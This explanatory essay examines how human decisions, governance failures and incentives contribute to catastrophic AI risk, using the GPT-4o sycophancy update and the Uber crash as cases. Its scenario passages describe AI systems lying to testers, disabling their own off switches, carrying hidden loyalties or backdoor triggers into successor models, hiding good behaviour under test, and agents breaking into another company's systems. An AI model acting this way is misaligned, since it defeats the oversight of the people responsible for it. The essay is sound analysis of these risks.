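# Human judgement and governance failures as a source of risk from advanced AI

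## What kinds of AI risk are there, and who makes the decisions?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, or the ways in which people build and use them, cause harm on a very large scale. Definitions of "very large" vary. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on the most advanced AI models, sets the threshold at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. Some writers mean far worse events, up to human extinction.

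A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are known as frontier developers. California's law defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Much of the worry about these companies' products concerns misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. A mild example comes from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Researchers call this pattern sycophancy, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed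 with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early diagnosis. In one stage of training, a set of reward signals scores the model's answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

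People chose those reward signals and decided to release the result. A governance failure is a breakdown in how an organisation makes, checks or corrects such decisions, for example when a board lacks information or a warning doesn't reach anyone who can act on it.

### Misuse, accidents and structure

Analysts long divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse covers people who use AI for unethical ends, such as faking a video of a politician or fitting a drone with explosives. Accidents cover systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road, and would include misaligned AI. This division suggests that governments can address misuse by restricting access and punishing offenders, while engineers can address accidents by making systems more reliable and easier to inspect.

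Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both headings focus attention on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the machine that malfunctioned, while the causes often lie further back. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at the incentives and competition around a technology. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but on one prominent (and contested) reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped to bring on a war that few of them wanted.

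One proposed test for whether a risk is structural is to imagine one person or company behaving better. If the danger would stay about the same, its causes are largely structural. Similarly, after an avalanche, asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking who set it off.

AI can change the situations in which people make decisions. If it helped one state track another's hidden nuclear missiles, the second state might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Existing pressures from careers, markets and rivalry between states also shape how people build AI, and for decisions inside companies these pressures matter more than the changes AI brings about.

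The three headings overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that view, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much incentives contributed to a particular danger.

### The Uber crash

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main modern example shows how several causes can combine. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the braking off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad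 beside competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

Nine months after that essay, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its final report, which complicated the story. According to the report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet away. The software then switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never labelled her a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed the label, it also discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the neighbouring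 lane. Although the car had detected her in good time, it did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Braking was then unavailable for two reasons. The car, a Volvo, had its own factory-installed automatic emergency braking, but Uber had arranged for it to shut off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Uber's software also held back hard braking for one second after registering an emergency, because its designers worried about false alarms. If the strongest braking they allowed could no longer prevent a crash, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. After that second, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. Volvo later simulated the crash with its factory system switched on and perfect sensors. The car avoided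 Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

The evidence on motive is mixed. Matousek and Bort, citing employees and documents, reported in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that the braking was turned off partly to impress the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a demonstration ride planned for about April. But Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture* adds that the engineers cited safety. It also describes a test driver whose car braked so violently at people on the pavement that his head kept hitting the headrest over three hours. Braking hard for no reason is dangerous too. The demonstration ride is a plausible part of the explanation, but the evidence for it comes from journalists' sources rather than the official findings. It is more telling that, after the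 crash, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and ran Volvo's emergency braking alongside its own software. The technical conflict was real, but Uber could have solved it earlier.

The NTSB named the inattention of the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, as the probable cause. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, this looks like an individual failure, since a change in her behaviour that night would probably have saved Herzberg. Over thousands of nights it looks less like one, because people are very poor at watching a machine that rarely fails. Uber had done little about this problem. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two operators to one, and supervisors rarely looked at the video from the cameras facing the driver's seat. The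 NTSB traced these lapses to an inadequate safety culture, and also faulted Arizona's transport department for weak oversight of testing.

Days before the crash, the head of Uber's self-driving truck operations also warned top management that the cars were "routinely in accidents", with a car damaged nearly every other day in February, according to a leaked email reported by Fortune (2018). Uber continued testing. Its records, as summarised by the NTSB, show a lower rate, with 37 earlier crashes and incidents over about eighteen months. In most of these, another vehicle hit the test car. The records cover only cars that were driving themselves, which may partly explain the difference.

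### Four sources of catastrophe

One road death is too small a harm to count as a catastrophe in California's sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the possible causes of harm on a catastrophic scale into four groups.

- **Malicious use:** people deliberately use AI to do great harm, for example to design a pathogen.
- **AI race:** competition pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe systems, or to hand control to them, although this is in no one's interest.
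- **Organisational risks:** accidents arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organisations that develop them.
- **Rogue AI:** people lose control of systems more capable than themselves, which may deceive their developers or seek power.

Malicious use corresponds to misuse in the older scheme, and the AI race corresponds to structural risk. The newer scheme splits the old category of accidents into rogue AI, which covers failures that begin in the machine's own goals, and organisational risk, which covers failures that begin with the people around it. This split is the useful step for anyone interested in human judgement.

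Organisational risks include staff accidentally leaking a dangerous model or failing to prevent its theft, and managers underfunding safety research or suppressing employees' concerns. A company might also mislead itself about how safe its work is. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that work presented as safety research often makes a model more capable too, so overall risk can rise while a safety score improves. They call overstating one's commitment to safety "safetywashing". Small errors can also create risk. At OpenAI, researchers tidying up code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward in training, and a model meant to give uplifting answers learned overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit text.

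Hendrycks and colleagues also hold that organisations can fail even without competitive pressure, and cite the explosion at Chernobyl, a state-run reactor with no commercial rival. If they are right, ending the race between AI companies would leave much of the danger. Their evidence is a set of selected disasters, which shows that such failures happen but gives little indication of how often. The two categories also overlap in practice. Uber's crash belongs in both, because its unit faced competition and lacked a safety plan.

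### From training to release

The GPT-4o update shows where people make decisions in the life of a model. Long before release, a company's chief executive sets priorities and divides up money and computing power, within limits that the board and investors accept. Researchers then choose the training data and reward signals. In this case, they combined several candidate changes into one model after each had looked beneficial when tested individually.

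OpenAI then ran automated tests of skills and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for faults such as deception more to track progress than to stop a release. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the danger for some time. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but some of the experts who tried it by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

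The company had favourable numbers but a few people were uneasy, and it launched the new version. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". It wrote that "we" decided, without naming anyone, so it is unclear whether the chief executive or a product team made the choice. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI has since promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when the evidence is a tester's impression.

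OpenAI was able to reverse course quickly because the model ran on its own computers and the harm built up gradually. Neither would be true of a model that thieves had copied.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend two further checks on a chief executive who wants to launch a model. A chief risk officer, who is a senior executive, would review every decision to train a model or widen its use. An internal audit team, independent of management, would check whether safeguards work and report directly to the board. A job title gives limited protection, however. In a fictional story that accompanies the recommendations, a risk officer objects to a new model but approves it anyway after every other executive opposes her.

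### What boards, investors and regulators can do

The chief executive answers to the board of directors. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose law puts the business under the board's direction. The board can appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve or refuse budgets and mergers, demand information, and order the company to delay a product. It acts by vote, so a single worried director can ask questions but cannot give orders. Directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty, and Delaware's courts expect them to make a good-faith effort to ensure that they are told about the gravest risks. If directors meet these duties, judges rarely second-guess an informed decision made in good faith, whether it is to launch or to wait. In practice, the board's control is limited because most directors work part-time and depend on management for much of what they know.

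Shareholders usually elect the directors and can replace them. Investors also have informal power, because a company cannot easily ignore them when it needs billions of dollars for its next model.

In an ordinary company, directors must serve the shareholders' interests. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose and, in Delaware, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are both public benefit corporations. This form legally protects directors who give up profit for safety, but it does little to force them to do so. The law lets directors judge how to balance profit and purpose, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that balance, so members of the public whom the company harms cannot enforce the purpose.

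Regulators are outside the company and have only the powers that legislators give them. California requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risks and respond to them. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law does not require developers to get the state's approval before training or releasing a model.

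The law would probably have made little difference to the earlier GPT-4o update, had it been in force. Sycophancy fits none of the law's four kinds of critical incident, which involve physical injury, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its developer to escape control. Developers must disclose "substantially modified" versions of their models, but each developer describes in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial.

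## How can human decisions cause a catastrophe if the AI is the danger?

If a misaligned AI system killed a great many people, its behaviour would be the immediate cause. But people would have trained the system, judged it ready and given it access to whatever it used to do the harm. Most disasters have several causes, and removing any one of them might have prevented the outcome.

People who call human judgement a source of AI risk may mean any of three things. The first is reckless release, in which a company puts out a misaligned system despite signs that something is wrong. The second is disastrous use, in which a system does exactly what its operators ask, and they ask for something terrible. The third is that the decision to build such systems at all is the root cause, whatever happens afterwards. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and the remedies differ.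 Leaders who listen to warnings would help prevent reckless release, while limits on what any one person can order an AI to do would help more against disastrous use. If the mistake is building the systems at all, running AI companies better would do little to fix it.

### Reckless release

OpenAI's launch of the flattering GPT-4o update, despite some testers' unease, followed this pattern on a small scale. A catastrophe would need a far more capable system with a far worse fault. For example, a company might find that its new model sometimes lies to testers about what it has done. Its engineers might be unable to work out why, and with a rival about to launch, the chief executive might decide the problem can wait.

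"Release" here includes a company's internal use of a model, because a company that has a model write code or run experiments on its own computers gives it the opportunity to do harm, even without a public launch.

This route to catastrophe needs both a dangerous system and leaders who go ahead despite testers' warnings. Ignoring the testers would have done no harm if the model had been safe, but since it was dangerous, holding it back might have prevented the catastrophe. How much blame the leaders deserve also depends on how strong the evidence behind the warning was. Overriding a tester's vague unease is much easier to excuse than overriding a repeatable experiment in which the model disabled its own off switch.

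### Disastrous use

People can use AI to disastrous effect even when it doesn't malfunction. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine an extreme case, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize power over a country. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think the people most likely to attempt such a coup are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

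Even dictators have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can stall and workers can strike, which spreads some power through society. AI systems that replaced those people would remove this check. A head of state might push for military robots that follow his orders even when they break the law. A company's leader might have its models built to be secretly loyal to him, and those models could then pass that loyalty on to the later models they helped design. Or a few executives or officials might keep the most capable systems for their own use and hide what those systems could do. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces were unable to intervene, so a coup would not require control of the whole army.

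Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a story set in 2030. The US government puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of all its frontier AI work, and he gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon. He follows the advice of an AI that nobody else can consult and has a secret loyalty to himself built into every future system. Security tests miss it, and the army installs the systems in its drones and tanks. When the president moves to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. The AI obeys him throughout, and at the start he may sincerely have believed he was preventing something worse.

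The scenario is speculative, and some parts of it have more evidence than others. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until a particular trigger appears, so secret loyalties are technically possible. It is much less clear that anyone could hide such a loyalty from determined military auditors, although Davidson and colleagues think detection could be very difficult if one project were far ahead of the bodies overseeing it.

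Whether Reeves's systems count as misaligned depends on whose intentions matter. They do what he wants, which is not what the army or the government intended. The two dangers can also make each other worse. In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter suggested that if rule by a human usurper were only a tenth as bad as rule by a misaligned AI, and prevented it, efforts to stop coups might do more harm than good. Someone replied that most people would oppose the plotter, who therefore couldn't rely on them to supervise the AI. The attempt, they argued, would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power itself, perhaps keeping the plotter as a figurehead for a while.

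### Building at all

Both kinds of disaster require a capable AI system, so both depend on the decision to build one. They also depend on the decision to generate electricity, so this dependence alone explains very little. The decision to build is a more interesting cause if the builders knew of a serious danger and could have refrained.

Leaders of several AI companies have said publicly that their technology could be catastrophic, so they could hardly claim ignorance if it were. It is harder to say whether they could have chosen not to build it. Each can argue that if their company stopped, a less careful one would take its place. This argument serves their interests, but formal models of technology races suggest that the pressure is real. One company stopping alone is therefore very different from all of them agreeing to stop.

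### An example with invented numbers

Some arithmetic shows how the claims fit together. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose a company's new system has a 20% chance of being misaligned. Testing reveals a warning sign in half of all misaligned systems and in no aligned ones. When leaders see a warning sign, they release the system half the time and otherwise shelve it for good. They release every system that shows no warning sign. Of the misaligned systems they release, 30% cause a catastrophe.

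Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 would be misaligned. Leaders would release 50 of the 100 that gave a warning and all of the 100 that did not. Thirty per cent of these 150 systems would cause a catastrophe, which makes 45. People would put 2% of the 800 aligned systems to disastrous use, causing another 16. The total is 61 catastrophes per 1,000 systems, a probability of 0.061.

Let *m* be the probability of misalignment, *w* the share of misaligned systems that give a warning, *p* the share of warnings that leaders override, *c* the chance that a released misaligned system causes a catastrophe, and *u* the chance that people cause a catastrophe with an aligned one. The total risk is then *mc*(1 − *w* + *wp*) + (1 − *m*)*u*.

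We can now change one thing at a time. If leaders heeded every warning, the only misaligned systems they released would be the 100 that gave none. The risk from misaligned systems would fall from 0.045 to 0.03, and the total to 0.046. If engineers could instead align every system perfectly, the risk from misalignment would vanish, but people could put 1,000 obedient systems to disastrous use rather than 800. The total would then be 0.02, slightly more than the original 0.016 from disastrous use. If people never put an aligned system to disastrous use, the total would be 0.045, and if nobody built any of the systems, it would be zero.

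Preventing leaders from overriding warnings would remove 25% of the risk, preventing disastrous use 26%, preventing misalignment 67%, and not building the system 100%. These figures add up to far more than 100% because some catastrophes have more than one cause. Fifteen of them needed both a misaligned system and a leader who overrode a warning, so removing either cause would have prevented all fifteen, and each cause is counted in full. Similarly, if a fire needs both a gas leak and a lit match, one can blame either for all of the damage. There is therefore no single percentage of AI risk that comes from human judgement. The online post co-written by Jess Whittlestone makes much the same point about structural risk.

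How much it would help if leaders responded better to warnings depends heavily on how often warnings come before the danger. The table varies only that frequency and keeps the other numbers fixed.

| Misaligned systems that give a warning | Catastrophes from misalignment per 1,000 systems, if leaders heed half of warnings | If leaders heed every warning | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 | 54 | 5% |
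| 50% | 45 | 30 | 33% |
| 90% | 33 | 6 | 82% |

The leaders are equally reckless in all three rows, but better judgement would prevent most of the catastrophes in the bottom row and hardly any in the top row.

Real decisions are harder than this, partly because tests raise false alarms. If one in ten aligned systems also set off a warning, 80 of the 180 warnings would be false, and a leader who shelved every flagged system would lose 80 aligned ones. Uber's engineers faced a similar trade-off when they held back emergency braking to avoid unnecessary stops.

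A clean test doesn't prove that a system is safe either. In the original example, 900 systems give no warning, and 100 of these are misaligned. Releasing all 900 leads to 46 catastrophes, including those from disastrous use, so a leader who knew these numbers and released a system that gave no warning would be accepting a risk of about 5%.

Deciding not to build a system also helps less when there are rivals. If one company held back but another was 80% likely to build an equally dangerous system instead, the first company's decision would prevent only about 12 of the 61 catastrophes, while an agreement that bound everyone would prevent all 61.

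### Accident, misuse or neither

The leaders in the example who override a warning don't want a catastrophe, but they aren't blameless, so they don't clearly fit the old division between accidents and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) argued that both words are misleading. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably permanent.) "Accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the outcome, which excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests that someone wanted the harm. He expects something in between, where people don't wish to destroy the world but will accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit. He compares the problem to climate change and considers most existential risk from AI to be structural.

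Several readers disagreed about the word "accident". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said that calling a company's product failure an "accident" tends to invite blame, as it did with Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes. He thought "structural" was more likely to excuse people, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but worried that people would then just tell developers to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that discourage care. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, noted that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame. He also wanted some such word because newcomers often assume, even after many corrections, that a warning about AI killing everyone must be about somebody who wants that to happen.

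One reader proposed replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group long known for its pessimism about AI, replied that this would backfire. He argued that researchers who heard about "recklessness risk" would notice no reckless feelings in themselves and conclude that the warning was meant for someone else. He also thought the label would lead people to argue about developers' psychology instead of examining the properties of the AI itself. Bensinger himself objected to "accident" because it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

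Bensinger is right that feelings are a poor guide. Few of the people in the example would feel reckless, least of all those who released a system after a clean test. But negligence in law is mainly about conduct. A court considers whether someone took reasonable care, and a person can fail to do so with a clear conscience. One can judge an AI company the same way, by what it tested, what the tests found and who had the power to stop the release, without knowing what its chief executive was thinking. The AI's properties still matter, because they determine how much care is reasonable.

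Krueger later added that he objected mainly to treating "accident" and "misuse" as a complete list, and Byrnes agreed with him on that point. Byrnes imagined a war in which each side orders its AI to win and the fighting wipes out humanity. Both AIs do as they are told, neither side intends the outcome, and neither need be a "bad actor". Such a disaster fits neither "accident" nor "misuse" as Byrnes uses the words.

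Byrnes and Krueger also argued about whether the world could choose never to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. Byrnes had drawn a chart in which researchers write a manual for making AGI and the world then has to follow it. Krueger objected that the world could also decide to leave dangerous technology unbuilt indefinitely. He thought "never ever create AGI" would be a much easier rule to agree on than a rule against building it until it is safe. A total ban would at least be simpler, since nobody would have to settle what counts as safe. Byrnes thought people might delay AGI but could not put it off forever, and would then need the manual.

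### The case that no builder is careful enough

Bensinger's colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, take the point about the AI's properties much further. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that no builder, however careful, can yet safely make a superintelligent AI, one that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. If they are right, even wise leaders would cause a disaster by building such a system now, though reckless leaders may cause it sooner.

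Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how developers make modern AI. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well. Developers don't write the model's goals into it line by line, and nobody can yet read them reliably from the result. Many different drives could produce the same good behaviour during training but lead to different behaviour later. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste but supply almost no energy.

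A highly capable system with unintended goals would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, since both would help with almost any goal. Developers can test such a system only while it is too weak or too confined to do this. The decisive test comes when the system could succeed, and a failure then would leave nobody able to fix the problem and try again. Similarly, engineers can test a space probe for years on the ground but can't reach it after launch, though they at least understand the physics. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers have no comparable science, and that good intentions, an independent board and a large safety team would not supply one.

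Suppose that 95% of systems are misaligned, that only 10% of these give a usable warning, and that 95% of the misaligned systems released cause a catastrophe. (These numbers are also invented, and are not Yudkowsky and Soares's.) Under the formula, a company that overrides half its warnings has an 86% chance of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, compared with 81% for a company that heeds every warning. It would be odd to spend much effort turning the first company into the second. Doing so might even cause harm, if the careful company's good reputation persuaded governments to let it carry on.

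MIRI's own governance researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), were less absolute, writing that the default course has "a high likelihood of catastrophe, including human extinction". They listed misuse by malicious actors, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule alongside a failure to control powerful AI. People can therefore consider misalignment the main danger without thinking it is the only one.

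If nobody can build the system safely, then whether a catastrophe happens depends on whether someone tries to build it, and that is a human decision. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and call for an international halt. They reject the idea that the same project would be much safer if better people ran it. Their argument therefore counts heavily against a programme of improving boards and chief executives, but does little to weaken the claim that human choices cause the risk.

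Another reply is to dispute the premises, because developers have more control than evolution had. They can choose the training data, run the same test thousands of times, study a model's internal workings and change their methods when something goes wrong. A flawed system also doesn't necessarily try to seize power. GPT-4o's flaw was flattery, which OpenAI noticed within days and reversed. If faults in more powerful systems are similarly visible and limited, developers can learn from them, and the table's bottom row is closer to the truth than its top row.

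Yudkowsky and Soares make the good point that a system able to recognise a test has a reason to behave well during it. Success with weaker models is then only modest evidence about stronger ones. This justifies deep uncertainty about whether warnings will come, but being confident that they won't requires a further argument.

The formula treats the probability of misalignment as fixed, but that probability depends partly on how much time and money people spend on the problem before they build. If a slower schedule cut it from 0.2 to 0.1 in the original example, the total risk would fall from 0.061 to about 0.041. That is a bigger improvement than perfect attention to warnings would bring, and leaders could choose the slower schedule before any test had found a fault. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the field needs far more time than any company would grant itself. They may be right, but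 in that case the shortage of time is part of the problem, and people are responsible for it.

### Problems that leaders cannot see

How leaders respond to a warning depends on whether they understand it. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, divides safety problems into two kinds. Legible problems are those that company leaders and policymakers can understand, and they are unlikely to allow a release while these appear unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure, difficult or commonly overlooked, so leaders may well release a system without solving them. Dai says this division is a simplification and that legibility is really a spectrum.

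Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have little value for preventing an existential catastrophe, or may even make one more likely. A visible, unsolved problem gives leaders a reason to wait, and while they wait, researchers can work on the problems that leaders don't see. Once someone solves the visible problem, leaders go ahead with the release and researchers lose that time. The worked example seems to contradict Dai's conclusion, because repairing every system that gives a warning would prevent as many catastrophes from misalignment as shelving those systems, but the example leaves out this effect of timing.

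Dai's argument depends on leaders delaying release until the problems they can see are solved. But competition might lead a company's executives to release a system even if they fully understood that it had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. In that case, solving visible problems would be useful and wouldn't hasten release. The argument works best for a company with cautious leaders, and it suggests that caution may not be enough, because they could still release a system with a danger they didn't understand.

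A comment under *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* suggests that the most important hidden problem may be that leaders don't realise they shouldn't base decisions on visible problems alone. In a companion post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai lists obscure problems he has tried to explain over the years. Several are about people, including the difficulty of winning a race while taking safety seriously and the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good. He says he feels somewhat hopeless about explaining all of them to the people who matter, even with the greatest plausible effort.

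Dai's distinction partly reconciles blaming leaders with blaming the technology. Whether a danger is visible depends on the AI, but also on how many people look for it, whether they can explain it and whether anyone in authority has time to listen. If a problem is plain to three researchers but unknown to the board, only the researchers have been warned.

Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect control of AI to stay mainly with people and organisations. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a tool that will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They think people can keep control without a scientific breakthrough, using familiar methods such as monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a system can access, and that a growing share of human work will consist of this. If they are right,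 misaligned systems will rarely cause serious harm unless an organisation has been careless, and catastrophes will come mostly from how people use and supervise AI.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, calls the view that control needs no technical breakthrough "deeply wrong". It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That objection seems fair, since effects that start slowly could still speed up. People's experience of controlling machines less capable than themselves may also be a poor guide to controlling more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's methods also work only if organisations apply them, as OpenAI found in July 2026, when its agents broke into another company's computers during an evaluation. Even on this optimistic view of the technology, much depends on how well organisations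 do dull and expensive work.

### What 272 experts estimated

No experiment can measure how often these causes would lead to a catastrophe, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. The largest recent comparison of AI risks of this kind is a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see the others' answers and reasons and may revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 finished all three. To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance.

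The study covered 24 risks, and on most questions the experts rated only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 points across five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

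Harm counted as catastrophic, the top level, if it involved more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or something of similar gravity, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, which presents the results, says that if a risk could do several kinds of harm, experts were to use the most severe level that applied. An AI failure that cost $100 billion but killed nobody would therefore count as catastrophic, so the experts' figures are not estimates of the likelihood of human extinction.

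Under business as usual, the experts gave competitive dynamics, meaning races that lead companies or states to release unsafe systems, an average 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues report that the estimate for misaligned AI falls by 8 percentage points, to 9%, with pragmatic measures, which implies about 17% without them. The estimate for governance failure is about 14%, based on PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade-press account of the study, and on the 14–17% range that Saeri and colleagues give to cover both governance failure and competitive dynamics.

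A supplement of written comments includes a much higher figure for governance failure, 40%. The figure appears above one anonymous expert's explanation and seems to be that person's own estimate, so it should not be taken as the panel's view.

The study used "governance failure" to mean regulation and oversight that fail to keep up with AI, rather than breakdowns inside companies. It has no separate estimate for bad decisions by company boards and executives. Some of those decisions would fall under competitive dynamics, which includes the hasty release of unsafe systems. Others would fall under misaligned AI, because the definition given to the experts allowed for faults that people introduce during design and development.

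The categories overlap so much that the small differences between them mean little. If competition led a company in a country with weak regulation to rush out a misaligned system, the resulting catastrophe could belong under all three headings. The expert who gave 40% called governance failure a direct cause of races and unsafe releases. Another raised their scores for competitive dynamics after concluding that many severe outcomes trace back to companies cutting corners. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) therefore cautions against adding the probabilities together. The estimates are also uncertain. The 95% interval for competitive dynamics runs from 12.0% to 21.6%, which includes the averages for all three risks.

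The absolute levels call for even more caution. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than other experts, and only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although they counted only events that killed far more people, in one case 800 million. The answers also date from autumn 2025, and AI has advanced a lot since.

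The effect of pragmatic measures is perhaps more informative than the ranking. With such measures, the estimate for competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%, and the estimate for misaligned AI roughly halved. So these experts thought reasonable efforts could reduce the risk from misalignment but not eliminate it. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading too much into the size of the falls, because larger risks had more room to shrink and each expert may have imagined different measures.

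The panel also rated how responsible different groups were for dealing with each risk. For nearly all 24 risks, the experts placed developers of general-purpose AI in the top two of five levels of responsibility, and they gave similar ratings to governments, regulators and standards bodies. One expert held developers responsible because they decide a model's design and settings. The panel gave much lower ratings to users and the general public, whom it judged most exposed to the harm.

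## Why do capable, well-meaning people make reckless decisions?

Few of the people who run frontier AI developers want a catastrophe, and most of them are unusually capable. Psychologists and economists have proposed several reasons why such people might take reckless risks anyway. These explanations concern individual judgement, how groups talk, or how rivals respond to each other. The strength of the evidence varies a great deal, and some famous results have held up worse than their reputation suggests.

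### Standing by a bad decision

Escalation of commitment means continuing to invest in a course of action as evidence mounts that it is failing. In the classic experiment, from 1976, the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 students at the University of Illinois to play the financial officer of a struggling company. Some students chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, while others learned that another officer had already chosen. All of them then read five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further, and split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students gave the chosen division the most money when they had picked it themselves and it had done badly. Staw attributed this to self-justification, since giving the failing division more money let students avoid admitting a mistake.

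Later experiments support only part of this. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated Staw's procedure with 400 online participants. As in the original, people gave more to a division they had picked than to one they had inherited. But they gave more after good results than after bad ones, the reverse of what Staw found, and there was no sign that responsibility had a special effect after a failure. People who had picked a failing division gave it $8.4 million on average, compared with $7.0 million from people who had inherited one. Both groups gave most of the money to the better division. This looks much more like modest loyalty to one's own choices than like spending more on a choice because it is failing.

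Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, didn't find even that much. Their 365 Polish-speaking participants simply put more money into whichever division was doing better. The Polish version left out a step in which Staw's students justified their first choice, and giving reasons may have strengthened the students' attachment to it.

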